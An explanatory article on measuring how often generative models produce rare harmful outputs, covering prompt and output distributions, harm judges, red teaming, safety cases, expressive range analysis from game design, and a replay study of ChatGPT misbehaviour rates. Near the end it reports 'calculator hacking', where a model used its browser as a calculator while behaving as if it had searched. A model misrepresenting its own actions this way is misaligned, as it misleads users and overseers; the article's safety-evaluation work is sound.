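# Mapping a generative model's whole output distribution before release: what it can show about rare harmful outputs

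## What is a model's output distribution, and why do its rare outputs matter?

A generative model is a program that produces new content, such as text, images or game levels, partly by chance. If someone asks a language model the same question twice, the replies will usually differ in wording and sometimes in substance. Developers test these models before release, but the public then uses them on a far larger scale. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. A harmful reply too rare to appear in testing may therefore appear every day in use. Estimating how often requires treating the model as a source of many possible outputs with different probabilities.

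### One prompt, many outputs

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The probability of the complete reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

Let x be the prompt, meaning everything the model receives before it starts to reply, including earlier turns of the conversation and any standing instructions from the developer. Let y be one complete output. Then p(y|x), read as "the probability of y given x", is the probability that the model produces exactly y in response to x. The model's output distribution for that prompt is the set of these probabilities, one for each possible y, and they sum to 1.

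Suppose a prompt asks for a primary colour. "Red" might have probability 0.5, "blue" 0.3 and "yellow" 0.19, leaving 0.01 for everything else, such as misspellings, refusals or an explanation of printing inks. Someone who asks once will almost certainly see one of the three common replies and learn very little about the rest. Longer replies have too many possibilities to list. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 replies of 100 tokens each, so researchers mostly study the distribution by sampling from it.

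The distribution also depends on the model's settings. Temperature, for example, controls how strongly the random draw favours likelier tokens. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same reply each time. This procedure is called greedy decoding. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, object to safety tests that rely on it, because a single deterministic reply leaves out the rest of the distribution. The objection matters whenever users receive sampled replies. For example, a developer who tests at temperature zero and releases at temperature one has tested a different distribution from the one users will sample from.

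### The prompts that people send

In use, a model receives many different prompts, some far more often than others. The prompt distribution q(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen use of the model begins with prompt x. Averaging over it gives the output distribution for the whole of that use:

p(y) = Σₓ q(x) p(y|x)

The sum runs over every possible prompt. Each term is the probability of receiving that prompt multiplied by the probability that the model then produces y. The total, p(y), is the probability that a randomly chosen use of the model produces y.

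So p(y) depends on the prompts as well as the model. For example, an assistant might receive only cooking questions, which it always handles safely, and questions about medicine doses, which it gets dangerously wrong once in a thousand times. If 1% of prompts concern doses, it gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 100,000. If a pharmacy chain adopts the same assistant and half the prompts concern doses, the rate rises fiftyfold, to one in 2,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) treats the probability of a severe behaviour as a property of the model and the prompt distribution together.

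Before release, nobody knows the distribution of prompts that users will send, so researchers need a substitute. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and let the new model write the next reply. Eshra and colleagues instead generate prompts by a fixed mathematical procedure, which makes comparisons between models fair, but they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. Past conversations are closer to real use, though people may ask new things of a more capable model.

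### From harmful outputs to risk

Counting harmful outputs requires a harm judge, the person or program that decides which outputs are harmful. Its verdict, h(x, y), is 1 if it considers output y a harmful response to prompt x, and 0 if not. The judge may be a panel of experts, a search for certain words, or a second language model with written criteria, and every harm probability depends on which judge is used. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge from the ideal criterion it stands in for, which they call the "oracle". For example, a company might care whether an expert would say an output violates its policy, while its test records only an automatic judge's verdict. The ideal criterion is also open to dispute. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) notes that people in different languages and cultures may judge the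 same content differently.

With a judge in place, each prompt has a prompt risk, the probability that it yields a harmful output:

r(x) = Σᵧ p(y|x) h(x, y)

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this quantity the elicitation probability, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls it query risk. Averaging it over the prompt distribution gives the overall harm rate, R = Σₓ q(x) r(x).

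Very different situations can produce the same low harm rate. A rate of one in a million might mean that every prompt carries a one-in-a-million risk, or that one use in a million begins with a prompt that always produces a harmful reply, while all other prompts are safe. In the first case a tester could eventually see the harm by repeating any prompt enough times, but in the second, repeating a safe prompt would never reveal it. Real use mixes the two. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, for instance, describes conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as extremely rare, so a random sample of prompts will contain few of them, however the model would respond.

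What happens over many uses is a further matter. Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful output over a stated number of uses. For n uses with prompts x₁ to xₙ, and an independent draw of each output, it equals

1 − (1 − r(x₁)) × (1 − r(x₂)) × … × (1 − r(xₙ))

The product is the probability that none of the uses causes harm. If the prompts are drawn independently from q and are not yet known, the expression simplifies to 1 − (1 − R)ⁿ.

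If a model has a harm rate of one in a million and is used a million times a day, it produces an average of one harmful output a day. The chance of at least one on any given day is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. About 37% of days have no harmful output, another 37% have exactly one, and the remaining 26% have two or more, which brings the average up to one. Angell and colleagues use the same figures in a footnote but treat the average and the probability as approximately equal, which works only when the average is far below one.

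At this fixed harm rate, the number of uses makes all the difference:

| Number of uses | Harmful outputs on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million (one day in the example) | 1 | 63% |
| 7 million (one week) | 7 | 99.9% |
| 365 million (one year) | 365 | practically 100% |

If a model produces harmful outputs at any rate above zero, the chance of at least one approaches 100% as uses accumulate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes these rare events as "eventual certainties". At a million uses a day, the rate would have to be under about one in 36 billion to keep the chance of a harmful output in a year below 1%.

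These figures assume that uses are independent, which is not always realistic. If a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards spreads on social media, thousands of people may try it on the same afternoon. Harmful outputs then come in clusters, so the same long-run average includes more days with no harm and some days that are much worse.

Tail risk is the risk from harmful outputs too rare to show up in an ordinary test but likely at the scale of real use. Jones and colleagues put typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of prompts, and a widely used model's traffic at billions a day. A harmful output expected less than once in the test but at least once in a day's use can go unseen until after release. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses the term more narrowly, for behaviour so catastrophic that it must never occur. Severity needs separate treatment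 because a yes-or-no judge gives a crude insult and a usable weapon recipe the same score of 1, even though an acceptable rate for the insult would be intolerable for the recipe.

### Whether a model can fail, and how often it will

Whether any prompt can make a model misbehave and how often the model will misbehave in use are separate questions that are easily confused. Red teaming, the deliberate search for prompts that make a model misbehave, addresses the first. The second requires a prompt distribution, q(x), because the frequency of misbehaviour is an average over prompts.

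Knowing whether a model can produce harmful outputs does not tell us how often ordinary users will get them, or vice versa. A red team may discover that a particular string of 40 nonsense characters reliably gets the model to give dangerous instructions. But hardly any ordinary user will ever type that string, so the discovery is almost no evidence of how often ordinary users will get harmful outputs. If every prompt instead had a prompt risk of one in a million, a red team that tried each prompt a few times would probably find nothing, yet at a billion uses a day the model would produce about a thousand harmful outputs.

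The existence question, taken literally, is also close to trivial for a language model, because standard sampling gives every token a probability above zero, and hence every possible text, including harmful ones. In practice, a red team looks for prompts whose risk is high enough for an attacker to exploit.

Test results are often reported in a form that can be mistaken for frequency in use. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that red teaming traditionally gave qualitative information about a system's weak points, but that researchers now routinely report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counted as successful. This rate depends on the distribution of attacks, which many studies never state, and it is not the rate that ordinary users will encounter. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI explains that it built its tests around cases that its existing models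 handled badly, and that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Williams and colleagues go further and judge that most tests before release provide limited evidence about frequency in use.

The Alignment Research Center suggests treating a red team as a process that generates prompts, with its own prompt distribution. One can then ask how likely that process is to produce a catastrophic prompt, even if it has not yet done so. This makes the question about attackers a question about frequency too. It matters because real use mixes ordinary and hostile prompts, and the mix can shift quickly once an attack becomes public.

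Expressive range analysis, a candidate method for the frequency question, comes from research on video games. *Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator* (Smith and Whitehead, 2010) studied the variety of levels that a program could produce. In this method, researchers sample a generator many times, score each output on chosen metrics (rules that turn an output into a number) and plot how the scores spread.

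### What a release decision requires

A developer who wants to justify a release needs an assurance argument, which is a structured case, with stated assumptions and evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long written such arguments, which they call safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough", the arguments give the reasons why the evidence shows that the system meets them, and the scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds. The developer has to start from the assumption that the system is unsafe and show otherwise. A test in which nothing went wrong is therefore not sufficient unless the developer can explain why a dangerous system would have failed it.

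The objectives can be extremely demanding. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, risk is unacceptable if a system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a system would stay within that limit only if the average chance of a message causing such an event were below about one in nine quintillion (9 × 10^18). No developer could verify this by counting outputs. The developer would have to argue from intermediate claims about how often the model gives dangerous help, how often someone is able and willing to act on it, and how often other safeguards would stop them. An estimated harm rate is evidence only for the first of these claims, and only if the harm judge is sound and the test prompts resemble those in use.

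Even a very good estimate would be only one part of the safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise safety cases for advanced AI that rest mainly on tests of the finished system. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because the planes did not crash in testing. They want evidence from every stage of a system's life, from design to retirement. Output measurements can be part of that evidence, but this criticism limits how much weight they can carry.

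It is uncertain whether expressive range analysis can fill that place. The method involves sampling a generator many times, measuring every output and plotting where the outputs fall. Game designers use it to see the variety in what a generator commonly produces, but a release decision may depend on outputs that occur once in a million uses or less. To inform that decision, the results would have to support a judgment about how often a generative AI model will produce rare, harmful outputs once the public has it.

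## How does expressive range analysis map a game level generator?

Video game developers often write a program, called a level generator, to build levels instead of drawing each one by hand. The generator combines random choices with a designer's rules, so each run produces a different level. But different levels can still feel the same. *Landmarks, Monuments, and Beacons* (2025) describes what the researcher Kate Compton called the "Oatmeal problem", in which people tend to find generated things too similar, however complex they are.

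In 2010, researchers usually presented a new generator by showing a few of its levels, sometimes with its speed or the number of levels it could make. Smith and Whitehead objected that such figures do not measure variety, since generating tens of thousands of levels in a few minutes is useless if many are effectively identical. In *Evaluating content generators*, Shaker, Smith and Yannakakis (2016) also question the use of examples, asking what five impressive levels reveal about a generator if the viewer ignored 50 others.

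A generator's expressive range is the space of levels it can create, including its bias towards particular kinds. To map it, researchers choose metrics, score a large sample of levels and plot the scores as a two-dimensional histogram. This is a grid with one metric along each axis, and the colour of each cell shows how many levels fell there. The researchers then change the generator's settings, repeat the process and compare the plots.

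Each plot is a simplified picture of the output distribution. If p(y) is the probability that the generator produces level y, then the probability of a cell C is

P(C) = Σ p(y), summed over every level y whose scores fall in C

If n out of N sampled levels land in the cell, n/N is an estimate of P(C).

### Launchpad and its two metrics

Smith and Whitehead tried the method on Launchpad, their level generator for two-dimensional platform games such as *Super Mario World*, in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles. Launchpad builds each short section of a level from a rhythm of player actions, such as three short hops, by choosing a piece of terrain or an obstacle to match each action. It then joins many sections into a level. A designer can set the type, density and length of the rhythms, how often each obstacle appears, and a line for the level to follow.

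They wanted metrics for properties that emerge from this process, not ones that simply measured the settings again. Shaker and colleagues explain that measuring difficulty after a designer has set it can only confirm that the setting works. For example, the platforms in one of Launchpad's levels lay almost perfectly along a straight line, but far from the line the designer had requested. A metric that only compared the level with the requested line would have missed how straight the level was.

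The first metric, linearity, measures how closely a level's platforms follow a straight line of any slope. Linear regression finds the line that best fits the midpoints of the platforms. The score is the average distance of the midpoints from that line, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A perfectly straight level scores 0, so a higher score means a less linear level.

The second metric, leniency, measures how forgiving a level is. Gaps, enemies and falls score +1, springs and stompers (obstacles that crush the player) score +0.5, moving platforms score −0.5, and jumps without a gap score −1. This scale is also the opposite of what its name suggests, since a higher score means a less forgiving level.

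Here is a small invented level with five evenly spaced platforms, measured in tiles, the square blocks that make up the level:

| Platform | Height | Height of fitted line | Distance from line | Obstacle before the next platform | Obstacle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Fall | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Spring | +0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | Gap | +1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | Moving platform | −0.5 |
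| 5 | 7 | 6 | 1 | None (end of level) | |

The distances add up to 4, an average of 0.8 tiles over the five platforms. If an average distance of 4 tiles counts as 1 on the rescaled axis, the level has a linearity score of 0.2 and is fairly straight. The obstacle scores add up to 2. Smith and Whitehead do not say how to combine these scores, but their leniency axis runs from −1 to 1, which fits an average. The average over the four obstacles is 0.5, so the level is somewhat unforgiving. The level adds one to the count in the map cell that contains the point (0.2, 0.5).

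Two numbers leave out most of a level's features. Smith and Whitehead called the second metric leniency rather than "difficulty", partly because difficulty depends on the order of the obstacles. Two enemies in quick succession score the same as two at opposite ends of the level. The obstacle scores also rest on the researchers' intuition, which is why Boucher, Smith and Telliel (2024), in *Axes of Characterizing Generative Systems*, class leniency as subjective and linearity as objective. If springs scored 0, the invented level would move from 0.5 to about 0.38, even though the level itself hadn't changed. The choice of metrics therefore affects everything a map can show.

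### What the map of Launchpad revealed

For the main map, Smith and Whitehead generated 10,000 levels, weighting every obstacle equally and allowing every type of rhythm. Linearity scores rarely rose above 0.7, and the levels clustered towards the linear end. The levels also leaned slightly towards unforgiving, probably because Launchpad has more unforgiving obstacles than forgiving ones.

The clustering of linear levels was unexpected. Smith and Whitehead attributed it to a small change they made late in development. Their early levels had lacked the repeated patterns of games such as *Super Mario World*, so they made the program slightly more likely to reuse an obstacle it had already chosen in the same section. When an obstacle changes the height of the path, repeating it makes the level straighter. For example, three upward jumps in a row form a staircase, and the midpoints of its steps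 lie on a rising straight line. They write that they would never have realised the extent of this unintended effect without the analysis.

The generator produced straight levels too often, a fault that only a large sample can show. Looking at levels one at a time would probably not have exposed it, because a single straight level is fine.

The evidence for the bias is stronger than the evidence for its cause. Smith and Whitehead did not report a comparison with the repetition switched off, which would have tested the cause directly. Some of their other plots do fit the explanation. Longer and denser rhythms, which contain more actions and so give the program more chances to repeat an obstacle, produced more linear levels. But the type of rhythm also mattered. Evenly spaced beats alone gave a wide spread of levels with no sharp peak, while uneven and random beats contributed heavily to the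 bias. Smith and Whitehead suspected that uneven and random beats sometimes leave too little time for longer jumps, so the program has fewer obstacles to choose from.

### Changing the settings and filtering the output

Comparing maps made under different settings can reveal a setting's side effects. When Smith and Whitehead set Launchpad to favour springs and falls, leniency changed more than when they favoured any other obstacle. Springs and falls keep the player in the air for a long time, so few rhythms have room for them. Launchpad filled the remaining places with other obstacles, which became more common than under the other settings.

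Danesh, a tool for the game development program Unity, automates these comparisons. The first version sampled 2,000 outputs per map, a compromise between Smith and Whitehead's 10,000 and the speed an interactive tool needs (Cook, Gow and Colton, *Danesh*, 2016). A later version samples 500 by default (Cook, Gow and colleagues, *Danesh*, 2021). A user can point at any spot on the map and see an output that landed there, which helps explain an outlier.

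Danesh can also show how a metric changes with a setting. Cook and colleagues varied the chance that each tile in a cave generator starts out as solid rock, and took 250 samples at each value. Raising the chance from 0.2 to 0.3 had a much smaller effect on the caves' average density than raising it from 0.3 to 0.4, and raising it beyond 0.5 had no effect. Testing only two values could therefore be badly misleading about the values between them. The effect of one setting can also depend on the value of another, and changing one setting at a time, as Smith and Whitehead did, can miss such interactions.

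Danesh can also draw a map from ten times as many samples, choosing the settings at random for each one. This may uncover kinds of output that the generator never produces under its current settings. But a single point on this map is weak evidence about the settings behind it. Cook and colleagues warn that if a user adopts the settings that produced an interesting output, those settings may usually produce something quite different.

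A developer can also change what players see by filtering the output. Launchpad makes many candidate levels and picks the best with two automatic tests, called critics. One measures how closely a level follows the designer's line, and the other how well its mix of obstacles matches the designer's request. Smith and Whitehead left the critics out of their main maps and then applied them separately. Only about 100 of the 10,000 levels scored well. Selecting for a straight line left highly linear levels, as expected, but selecting for the requested mix of obstacles preserved a good range on both metrics.

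A map of everything a generator produces can therefore differ greatly from a map of what reaches players. Mapping the filtered output also takes much more sampling. If 1% of levels pass, researchers need to generate about a million levels to plot 10,000 that pass.

### Comparing more metrics and adding users

A plot with two axes can show only two metrics. *Expanding Expressive Range* (Summerville, 2018) proposed richer comparisons that would rely less on hand-picked examples. One is the corner plot, a triangle of small charts. The charts on the diagonal show one metric each, and the others show every pair of metrics, which makes 21 pairs for seven metrics.

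Even charts of every pair of features can fail to reveal combinations that a generator never makes. Suppose a level may or may not contain gaps, enemies and springs, and a generator only makes levels with none of these features or exactly two. A chart of any two features will show levels with both, with neither, and with either one but not the other. Every chart looks full, yet the generator never makes a level with all three features or with only one.

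Summerville also considered generators that learn from human-made levels. Their developers commonly aim to capture the originals' design, but Summerville found that few had checked whether they succeeded. Plotting generated and original levels on the same axes is one way to check. But a generator could match the originals by copying them, so Summerville also proposed measuring how often pieces of the training levels reappear in the output.

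These maps describe a generator running by itself, but many generators have a user who steers them. Kreminski, Karth and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Mixed-Initiative Creative Interfaces via Expressive Range Coverage Analysis*, studied what difference the user makes. They used Redactionist, a program for making erasure poems, in which the user blacks out most of a text and the remaining words form a poem. The program's rules allowed 57,195 poems from one paragraph of source text. The researchers scored and plotted all of them, then marked on the plot 40 poems that four people had made with the program.

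The 40 poems were spread across most of the range, but few fell in its densest areas. The four people also had different habits; for example, one took words mainly from the start of the paragraph and another mainly from the end. All four tried very unlikely words at some point. Three of them each made two poems in an area of the map where the words were rare both in ordinary English and in the program's possible poems.

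This evidence is weak because the four participants were the researchers themselves. They acknowledge having an incentive to behave interestingly, and they tried to limit the problem by choosing their metrics only after writing the poems. Still, the study illustrates how people may seek out kinds of output that make up only a small part of what a generator can produce, so a map of the generator alone may be a poor guide to what its users will get.

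### What an empty cell means

Smith and Whitehead designed expressive range analysis to show how widely a generator's levels differ, which kinds it favours and which kinds are missing. Researchers find the answers mostly by looking at the charts. For this reason, *On the Evaluation of Procedural Level Generation Systems* (Withington, Cook and Tokarchuk, 2024), a survey of 86 publications on new generators, counts the method separately from numerical measures of diversity. Shaker and colleagues present the charts as an aid to understanding a generator and caution that they are not mathematical proofs of variety.

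A bright cell on the map is fairly easy to interpret because many levels landed there, but an empty cell could mean any of three things.

First, a cell may be empty because no such output can exist. In Danesh's cave maps, density is the share of tiles that are solid, and openness is the share of tiles with no solid neighbours. A completely solid cave has no open space, so the cell for maximum density and maximum openness must stay empty. A generator's own rules can also make some outputs impossible. For example, Launchpad cannot make a level in which the player chooses between routes. This limitation does not appear as an empty cell on its map, because neither of the map's metrics measures choice of route. Smith and Whitehead knew about it from the program's design.

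Alternatively, the generator can produce such outputs, but so rarely that the sample missed them. If a generator spreads its levels evenly over a map of 10,000 cells, each level has a one in 10,000 chance of landing in a given cell, and the chance that N levels all miss that cell is (1 − 1/10,000)ᴺ. A sample of 500 levels would leave about 95% of the cells empty, 2,000 levels would leave about 82% empty, and 10,000 levels would still leave about 37% empty, even though the generator can produce levels in every cell. Using fewer, larger cells would fill most of these gaps, but each cell would then group together levels that differ more.

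Shaker and colleagues suggest choosing the sample size by generating levels until the plot stops changing. This works well for common kinds of level but is much less reliable for rare ones, because the plot may stop changing long before one appears. A sample of 10,000 levels, for example, has about a 90% chance of missing a kind that comes up once in 100,000 runs.

The third possibility is that the researchers never ran the generator under the conditions that produce such outputs. A kind of level could be impossible under the default settings but common under others, so collecting more samples with the defaults would never fill the cell. Danesh's randomised map addresses this problem, though Cook and colleagues say only that an area that stays empty across all the random settings "can suggest" that the generator cannot produce such outputs.

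Researchers can sometimes determine whether an empty cell could be filled. Kreminski and colleagues listed every poem that Redactionist's rules allowed for their paragraph, so an empty cell on their map meant that no such poem was possible. With some generators, researchers can also try to fill a chosen cell. In *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2025) did this for *Super Mario Bros.* levels, with a limit of 15 minutes per attempt. Under their strictest rules, 177 of 200 attempts produced a level, two failed, and 21 ran out of time, leaving it unclear whether a suitable level existed.

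Game designers seldom need to know whether a kind of level is impossible or appears once in a million runs, because players will hardly ever see it either way. But the difference matters to the developer of a widely used model when the missing output is harmful.

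## How is such a map made for a model that answers prompts?

To draw a single map of a generative AI model that answers prompts, researchers first have to decide which prompts to send and how often to send each one, because each prompt has its own output distribution. A level generator such as Launchpad starts from a random number instead, so once a designer has chosen the settings, running the program 10,000 times gives a fair sample of what it produces.

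That decision can change the map completely. If P(C|x) is the probability that an output lands in cell C when the prompt is x, then the probability of the cell over all uses is

P(C) = Σₓ q(x) P(C|x)

where q(x) is the probability of each prompt, as before. Just as the same assistant gives dangerous answers about doses far more often in a pharmacy than in general use, the same model can fill quite different cells when the mix of prompts changes.

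Boucher and colleagues want to extend expressive range analysis to generative AI, and they name this choice of inputs as one of two obstacles. Developers usually build a level generator for one game, whereas companies offer chatbots for almost any purpose. Prompts made of random words would mostly produce outputs nobody wants, while a narrow set of prompts, such as requests for haiku, would not show how the model writes recipes. The other obstacle is the choice of metrics. Linearity is a meaningful metric for every platform level, but few metrics are meaningful for both a haiku and a recipe, and a metric that needs human judgement is hard to apply to thousands of outputs. Their paper is theoretical and offers a vocabulary for describing such choices, but it reports no experiments.

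### Repeating one prompt

The simplest way around the first obstacle is to map one prompt at a time. In *Expressive Range Characterization of Open Text-to-Audio Models*, Morse, Naderi and colleagues (2025) treat a model with a fixed prompt as a separate generator. Only the random numbers change between runs, so the method works as it does for Launchpad, and the map shows the output distribution for that prompt.

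Their first prompt was the single word "thunder". They began by listening to five clips from each of two models. Every clip from Stable Audio Open had a distinct thunderclap, while MMAudio produced a muffled rumble beneath the sound of rain, which was not in the prompt. They turned these impressions into two metrics, the time at which a clip is loudest and how loud that moment is compared with the clip's average. They then plotted 100 clips from each model. Stable Audio Open usually produced a pronounced thunderclap in the first two seconds. MMAudio rarely produced one, and the loudest moment could come anywhere in the ten-second clip.

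Morse and colleagues next tried 50 everyday sounds, such as rain, a crying baby and a can opening. They took the names from ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 real recordings, 40 of each sound. Three models each produced 100 clips per sound, for a total of 15,000. The thunderclap metrics were nearly useless for these sounds. Of the five sounds the researchers plotted with them, only the helicopter gave a clear result, because Stable Audio Open tended to produce fly-bys that grew louder and then faded.

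To compare all 50 sounds, the researchers needed metrics that apply to any audio, so they computed 180 numbers describing each clip's pitch, loudness and timbre (the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute playing the same note). For each of the three properties, they used principal component analysis to find the combinations of numbers along which the clips vary most. They plotted the top two combinations. Such a plot can show that a model's rain clips are all much alike, but its axes have no direct meaning, so a reader cannot tell from a clip's position what it sounds like.

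They also summarised how much each model's clips varied. Total variance is the sum of the variances along all the retained combinations, and the table gives it relative to the real recordings, which score 1:

| Source | Loudness | Pitch | Timbre | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stable Audio Open | 0.73 | 1.69 | 0.83 | 1.08 |
| MMAudio | 0.66 | 1.26 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
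| AudioLDM 2 | 0.42 | 1.12 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

All three models varied more than the real recordings in pitch and less in loudness and timbre. A high score is not always a good sign because, as Morse and colleagues point out, a model would gain variance by sometimes answering "sound of dog" with something other than a dog. The table also pools all 50 sounds, so it mixes variation within each sound with differences between sounds. A model that produced the same clip every time for a given prompt could still score highly if its 50 clips were very different from each other.

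A developer who already knows which prompt to worry about can estimate its prompt risk directly by repeating it. Rare outputs still require large samples, but the greater difficulty is that harm can come from prompts nobody thought to repeat. Morse and colleagues note that thunder-like sounds may turn up under prompts that don't contain the word "thunder". Dangerous advice about medicine doses may likewise appear in a conversation that began with a question about a pet's diet.

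### Generating prompts by rule

Researchers can cover more ground by writing a program that generates prompts. Keating, Schaffer and colleagues (2026), in *MADLIBS*, did this for text-to-music models, borrowing the idea from a word game in which players fill the gaps in a story. They compared five strategies, with 10,000 prompts for each:

- The blank strategy sends an empty prompt every time.
- Keyword mixing combines a mood, a style and an instrument, as in "tense lo-fi hip hop featuring acoustic guitar". There are four options for each, so only 64 prompts are possible.
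- The template strategy removes the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from captions of real songs and fills the gaps with other words from the captions.
- The grammar strategy picks a sequence of parts of speech, favouring those that are common in the captions, and then chooses a word for each position.
- The dependency strategy resembles the template strategy but also takes account of where each word stands in relation to the caption's first noun or verb.

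The researchers gave the prompts to three models, MusicGen, ACE-Step and DiffRhythm, and measured the key, tempo, instruments, silences and changes in loudness of the resulting 150,000 tracks. They wanted to know whether the music depended more on the model or on the prompt strategy.

That required a distance between two distributions. For categorical features such as key, Keating and colleagues used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the categories' probabilities. If one model writes 50% of its tracks in C major, 30% in G major and 20% in other keys, and another writes 30%, 30% and 40%, the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2. For numerical features such as tempo, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference between the two distributions in the share of tracks below any given tempo. Both distances run from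 0, for identical distributions, to 1.

For every feature, they measured the distance between each pair of models under the same strategy, and between each pair of strategies for the same model. With the blank prompt left out, the median distance between strategies was typically about a quarter of the median distance between models. With it included, the ratio was a little over a third. For the largest distances, the ratio was 78% without the blank prompt and 95% with it, so an extreme change of prompts could matter almost as much as a change of model. Still, the grammar strategy, with 10,000 different prompts, produced much the same mix of keys and instruments as the 64 keyword prompts.

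Keating and colleagues found that different prompting strategies produced similar distributions of music, each averaged over thousands of prompts. They conclude that the choice of model shapes the music more than careful prompting does, but averages can hide the effect of individual prompts. If the word "slow" always produced slow music and "fast" always produced fast music, two strategies that used both words equally often would have identical tempo distributions, even though a single word decided the tempo of every track. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an individual user has little control, and the researchers don't claim that their prompts represent what people ask for.

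The study also compares the extremes of generated music with those of human music, using a tail mass ratio:

M(A) = (share of generated tracks in region A) / (share of human tracks in region A)

Region A might be the range that holds the 5% of human tracks with the fewest instruments. A ratio of 1 means that generated tracks fall there just as often as human tracks. For all three models the ratio was above 2.5, so more than 12.5% of their tracks had that few instruments. Two of the three models also made too few tracks with many instruments. About 7% of the human tracks contained some silence, compared with 9% for ACE-Step, 8% for DiffRhythm and only 0.3% for MusicGen. However, MusicGen's tracks lasted 30 seconds and the other models' lasted 90, which left less time for a silence to occur in MusicGen's.

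A developer could use the same ratio to compare a new model's harmful outputs with an old model's. But the ratio is only reliable when both samples contain many outputs in the region. A sample of 10,000 has about 500 outputs in a 5% tail, but if harmful outputs are so rare that neither sample contains any, the ratio would be zero divided by zero. The two distances don't help either, because they would barely change even if such rare outputs became a hundred times more common.

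### Sampling from real use

Testing a model on fixed or generated prompts doesn't show how often an output will occur once the public has the model. Long before generative AI, software reliability engineers addressed a similar problem with the operational profile, a list of the things users do with a system and the probability of each. For a cash machine, the list would include withdrawals, deposits and balance checks. If testers choose test cases in proportion to these probabilities, the failure rate in testing is an estimate of the failure rate in use.

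Testers can also examine each kind of use separately and combine the results afterwards:

R = Σₖ wₖ rₖ

Here wₖ is the share of use in group k, and rₖ is the average prompt risk in that group. Weighting by use lets a developer test a rare but dangerous group heavily without exaggerating its part in the total. If usage changes but the prompts within each group stay much the same, the developer can change the weights without repeating every test.

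People can type anything into a chatbot, so nobody can write out the full profile of how it is used, but records of past conversations are a sample from that profile. Williams and colleagues therefore use a replay method, in which a new model writes the next reply in conversations that users had with an older one. Their 2026 study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. An automatic judge looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after each release the researchers applied the same judge to real conversations to see how accurate the predictions had been.

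For GPT-5.4, they fixed the predictions before looking at the outcomes, though they had improved the method after the model's release. A few of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies, show how the predictions fared:

| Kind of output | GPT-5.2 in use | Prediction for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
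| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The prediction for violent wrongdoing was exact. The predictions for hate and extremism got the direction of change right but were too low, and those for harassment and emotional reliance got the direction wrong. Over three releases, predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

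Williams and colleagues compared replay with an older kind of test, which uses prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly. For large changes in the kinds of content that both methods covered, replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and the older test did so in seven. For example, the older test found no extremist outputs in any of the four models, while the rate in real use went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6.

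Replay did less well against a much simpler method, which assumes that each rate stays the same as for the previous model. The researchers had predicted that replay would beat this method. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Many rates had barely changed, and for those the previous model's rate was hard to beat. Replay is therefore most useful as a warning of change, and a developer should look at both the replay estimate and the previous rate.

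The worst prediction concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because these prompts came from the model's real use, any remaining error had to come from differences between the test system and the real product. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors, and without them the biggest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Using prompts from an older model added surprisingly little error, at least between successive versions of the same product. Williams and colleagues warn that this may not hold for a model with major new abilities, which people may use in new ways.

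Even the company's own records are an incomplete sample. The study left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. If people with harmful plans prefer temporary chats, the replayed conversations will include too few of theirs.

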